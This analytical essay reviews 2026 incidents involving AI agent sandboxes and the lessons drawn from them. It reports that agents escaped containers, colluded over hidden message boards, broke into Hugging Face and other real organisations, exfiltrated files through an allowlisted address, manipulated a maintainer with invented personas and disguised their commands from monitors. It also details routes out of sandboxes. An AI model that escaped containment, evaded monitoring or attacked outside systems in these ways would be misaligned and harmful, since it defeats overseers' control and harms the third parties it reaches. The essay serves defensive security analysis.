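These layers stop different things, so strengthening one doesn't make up for a missing one. Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI tools, points out that a small virtual machine containing cloud credentials is not meaningfully safer than a container with the same credentials. In either case, the program can read the credentials and, if it has a network connection, send them out.

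### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic combines the layers differently in three products, mainly because their users differ in what they need and what they can judge.

The chat service claude.ai runs the agent's code in a container on Anthropic's servers rather than on the user's computer. The container uses gVisor, software that handles many of a program's kernel requests itself so that fewer reach the real kernel. This setup makes the agent fairly safe for the user but less useful, because its files disappear when the session ends and it can't open the user's own files. Most of the security work went into protecting Anthropic's servers and keeping customers' data apart.

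Claude Code has to work on a developer's own machine, with the developer's files. At first it relied on permission prompts, which users approved about 93% of the time. Anthropic then added a process sandbox that lets the agent read files but write only within the project folder, and blocks network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

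This design still relies on the user's skill. A program outside the sandbox decides which commands run inside it, so an injected instruction or a careless click can lead that program to run a command outside the sandbox. Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, which works only if they notice the problem.

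Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic thought it unreasonable to ask them to judge shell commands, so it put the agent in a full virtual machine. The machine can access only the folder the user has chosen and some of Claude's own settings. Credentials stay on the host computer. A company can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. Whenever the machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside so that the agent could still talk to the user and help find the fault, but the code the agent writes still runs inside the machine. The company considers the loss of security minimal. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some of them need to reach other programs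 on the computer. The virtual machine no longer restricts those tools, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

Isolation also hid the agent from companies' own security software, which monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour but can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

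| Product | Main limit | Harm still possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Damage inside the container | No access to the user's files, no lasting workspace |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox plus permission prompts | Damage to the project folder, and more if the user approves it | The user has to understand commands |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | Damage to the shared folder | Slow start, start-up failures, security software can't see inside |

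### Files that left through an approved address

Cowork's network allowlist included Anthropic's address because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the network filter let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

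An allowlist entry lets the agent use every function available at that address, so it was a mistake to assume that an approved address is safe whatever the agent does there. If a firm lets its contract agent contact a file-sharing site to download a template, the agent can also upload the contracts to anyone's account on that site, unless another rule prevents it.

Anthropic added a filter that lets a request through to its servers only if the request carries the session token issued to that virtual machine. The network limit now includes authentication, since it depends on whose account the agent is using as well as which address it contacts. The filter runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. This placement may be a weakness, because the filter lacks the protection of the two of Cowork's six main isolation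 mechanisms that operate from outside the virtual machine. Anthropic says those two would survive an agent taking full control of the machine.

### Files that outside programs trust

An agent that can write only to a project folder may still be able to affect the rest of the computer. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a series Pillar Security published in July, reports ways to get past the boundaries of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed in its sandbox and wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran, loaded or treated as safe.

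Code editors and similar tools read settings from a project folder, and some settings tell them to run a program. Developers have long assumed that a person wrote these settings. An agent that can write them can get a program outside the sandbox to do what the sandbox forbids. Cohen and colleagues also found incomplete lists of forbidden operations, commands approved by name without regard to their options, and powerful background services that the agent could ask to act for it.

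Anthropic had run into a related problem in Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let a project's files trigger code before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code ignore those files until the user had answered.

Lampson's transitivity rule covers only programs that the confined program calls. Here the outside program runs later without the agent calling it, so a designer who traced only the agent's calls would miss it. Cohen and colleagues come close to extending the rule, recommending that programs that run what an agent has written obey the same limits as the agent where possible. The contract agent could cause the same problem if it saved its renewal dates in a spreadsheet and a colleague's office software ran the spreadsheet's macros automatically.

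Pillar sells a product that monitors for these handovers, so it has an interest in the finding. But the developers have since fixed five of the seven reported problems, which is good evidence that the problems were real. Google accepted the two reports about Antigravity as valid, then downgraded them as difficult to exploit. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated the failures on their own and report no attacks on users.

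### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious failure of 2026 began in the environment where OpenAI trains and tests its agents. Each agent worked in its own container, and many had no direct access to the internet. To install software, they used Artifactory, a commercial package store that OpenAI ran on its own systems and that fetched packages from outside for them. Many of the agents shared one set of credentials for it. The store therefore gave agents a way out of the sandbox and a place to leave things for each other.

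OpenAI published this sequence of events in its technical report in August:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes in the store asking for missing files, and found each other's notes | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the store | A team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
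| 4–6 July | Sent so much traffic that the store stopped working | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and removed the shared credentials from new work |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after testing had resumed, and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Staff stopped the tests after a new alert and linked them to the Hugging Face break-in |

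Agents in separate sandboxes worked together through the message board. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on a public page and posted them for the others. To get results that would help others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test.

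Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after about 17,600 recorded actions. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

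The June alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and the staff who answered it already knew that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how important the messages were, and that it could have reacted sooner to some early signals. It estimates that the software it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate in hindsight, and another alert might not have prevented the break-in, since the June alert did not.

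This was a broken boundary, because the agents used previously unknown flaws to cross a limit that OpenAI had set. The original message board was a different kind of failure. The agents created it without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given them all permission to use the same store. The containers separated their computers, but OpenAI had set no limit on what the agents could leave for each other in that store.

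On 9 July, an agent that had escaped its container tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls at first blocked the connection. The agent then went through the package store, which had its own outside connection.

### One testing company, four developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found the break-ins by Claude described earlier. Its partner Irregular, which several AI developers hire to measure their models' hacking skills, had built the misconfigured tests. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew the test machines were connected to the internet.

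The affected organisations had weak passwords or pages that required no login, so Claude didn't need to discover any new flaws. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Another model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

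A week later, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular mistakenly left it with internet access. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, The News reports, and said the model had not escaped a sandbox. OpenAI described another case at Irregular, in which OpenAI's models attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. Google said the model had stopped each time after identifying the company as real.

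These boundaries were misconfigured, and the models went through the opening this left. A sandbox with no internet connection would have stopped them. The four developers' incidents share a testing company and, at least in Anthropic's and Meta's cases, the same fault, so they are not four independent tests of sandboxing. They are better evidence about the models, since systems from all four developers attacked real organisations once they could reach them.

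Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to work without internet access by default, keep the keys for reaching the model outside the sandbox, and verify the set-up before every test. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, and to check that each task has a solution. During the test, a monitor should end any run that goes beyond its scope.

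### When internet access was part of the design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and so it could measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

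In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier.

The virtual machines held, and none of the agents tried to break out of them or attack AISI's own systems. The network rules allowed the agents to contact anyone, so they could take the actions that caused the trouble without escaping. AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

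In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. This may have pushed them towards other routes, as with OpenAI's impossible tasks. But it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed.

An operator who thinks of web access as reading can easily forget that many websites also let visitors edit pages or submit forms. Willison (2026) summarises an outside investigation which found that OpenAI agents with limited web access for research tasks had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation later found edits by OpenAI's agents on its sites, along with hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison also quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications through a visa form on the US State Department's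 website.

| Failure | Assumption that proved wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Files uploaded from Cowork | An approved address is safe for any use | Never covered the action |
| Pillar's coding agents | What an agent writes in its folder stays harmless | Mostly never covered the action |
| OpenAI's first message board | Agents in separate containers cannot communicate | Never covered the action |
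| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | The package store gives access to packages only | Broken |
| Tests at Irregular | The test machines have no internet connection | Misconfigured |
| AISI's hacking exercise | Agents will use the internet only to get tools | Never covered the action |
| Public wikis and visa forms | Agents with web access will only read | Never covered the action |

### Weak parts or stronger agents

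Anthropic sees its own experience as support for using standard components. Across its three products, the hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's built-in restrictions were dependable, while the network filter Anthropic wrote itself let files out. Attackers had been testing the standard components for years before AI agents existed. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes a similar view of the summer's incidents, arguing that the outcome still depends on security fundamentals from the past three decades.

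Much of the record fits this view. Irregular's tests failed because of a setting, and AISI's tests failed because of a decision. According to Modal, a cloud computing service, OpenAI's agents used a badly protected application on its platform to take over one customer's container, but did not get into the rest of the platform. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found that models had used various misconfigurations, but it found no case of a model breaking the boundary of the company's own sandbox software.

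But in most of these cases the agents never had to attack the standard parts. Claude and AISI's agents were in sandboxes already connected to the internet, so they didn't need to break out. Their behaviour is evidence that operators leave openings, but little evidence of how long a good sandbox would withstand an agent trying to get out. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that the models it tested could reliably escape from containers with common misconfigurations but could not solve the hardest scenarios, and that every successful escape used a publicly known flaw.

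OpenAI's agents went further by finding previously unknown flaws in a standard commercial product, which counts against the view that only custom parts fail. OpenAI repaired the store in early July, but the agents found another way through it within about a day of the tests restarting. Willison notes that the release notes for the repaired product credit OpenAI's staff with reporting eight separate security flaws. This is the best evidence for the opposing view, that capable agents will eventually get past any boundary a company can build in practice. Cotra expressed that view when she called the effort to secure test environments a losing battle.

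The boundary the agents got past was fairly weak, however. Thousands of agents could write to the same store with shared credentials, and staff let a test continue after linking it to suspicious activity. The agents that took over part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July used a kernel flaw that was already public and, according to Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, had been known for weeks. OpenAI's report describes agents getting out of containers but doesn't describe any agent breaking through a hypervisor.

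A perfect hypervisor would not have protected Hugging Face either, because the agents escaped through the package store. The evidence does not fully support either view. Sandbox isolation itself has mostly held or gone untested, and the serious failures have come through services that agents could reach from inside. Every such service is part of the boundary, even if its makers never designed it to resist its own users. Stronger agents increase the risk because they are more likely to find flaws in these services.

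This is also why adding layers may achieve less than it seems to. If two layers each stop 99 attempts out of 100 and fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if both allow traffic to the same faulty service, an agent that can exploit it gets past both at once. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for risky work, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and a separate set around the wider cluster. It has also removed the package store from that environment.

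It is too early to know how well these changes work. Green reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in late September, about a month after publishing the changes, because an agent had managed to contact a chatbot on the internet.

How hard it is to build a good boundary depends largely on the agent's job. A research agent that installs software from across the internet needs a large and complicated service at the edge of its sandbox. The contract agent needs only forty files, a connection to its model and a way to send one message to finance, so a firm can run it in a virtual machine without general internet access and test each connection. An agent with a web browser is closer to OpenAI's case because it can reach millions of services, too many to check.

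### The runs that nobody reports

Companies publish accounts of boundaries that failed but rarely say how many runs tested a boundary and stayed inside it, so the incidents can't give a failure rate for sandboxes. Anthropic's figure of six break-ins in 141,006 runs comes close to one, but the total includes runs where Claude could have reached the internet and never tried, and the six happened where the sandbox was already open. The figure is some evidence of how often Claude attacks real systems under those conditions, but almost no evidence of how often it would defeat a closed sandbox.

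Failures can also go unnoticed, which biases the record in the other direction. Anthropic's first search missed the earliest of its four incidents, from January, which the company found only while gathering records for METR. Google knew about Gemini's break-ins in July but disclosed them in September, after a newspaper asked. Outside researchers uncovered the messages on public wikis and reported an attack OpenAI had not disclosed, by its agents on RubyGems, a public package store. Nobody can say whether unreported successes or undiscovered failures bias the record more.

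The logs are not fully reliable. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An agent's written reasoning can also be misleading. Anthropic first concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It later withdrew that claim as too strong, after finding that Claude had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real. Because of the same reasoning, one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the most worrying of the incidents.

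Most of these agents were also working on hacking exercises with their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that, with the instructions and software it uses in its products, its models attack outside systems less than a hundredth as often. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it describes the models' behaviour, not the strength of any sandbox. To measure that strength, companies would have to publish how many times agents tried to cross each boundary, including failed attempts.
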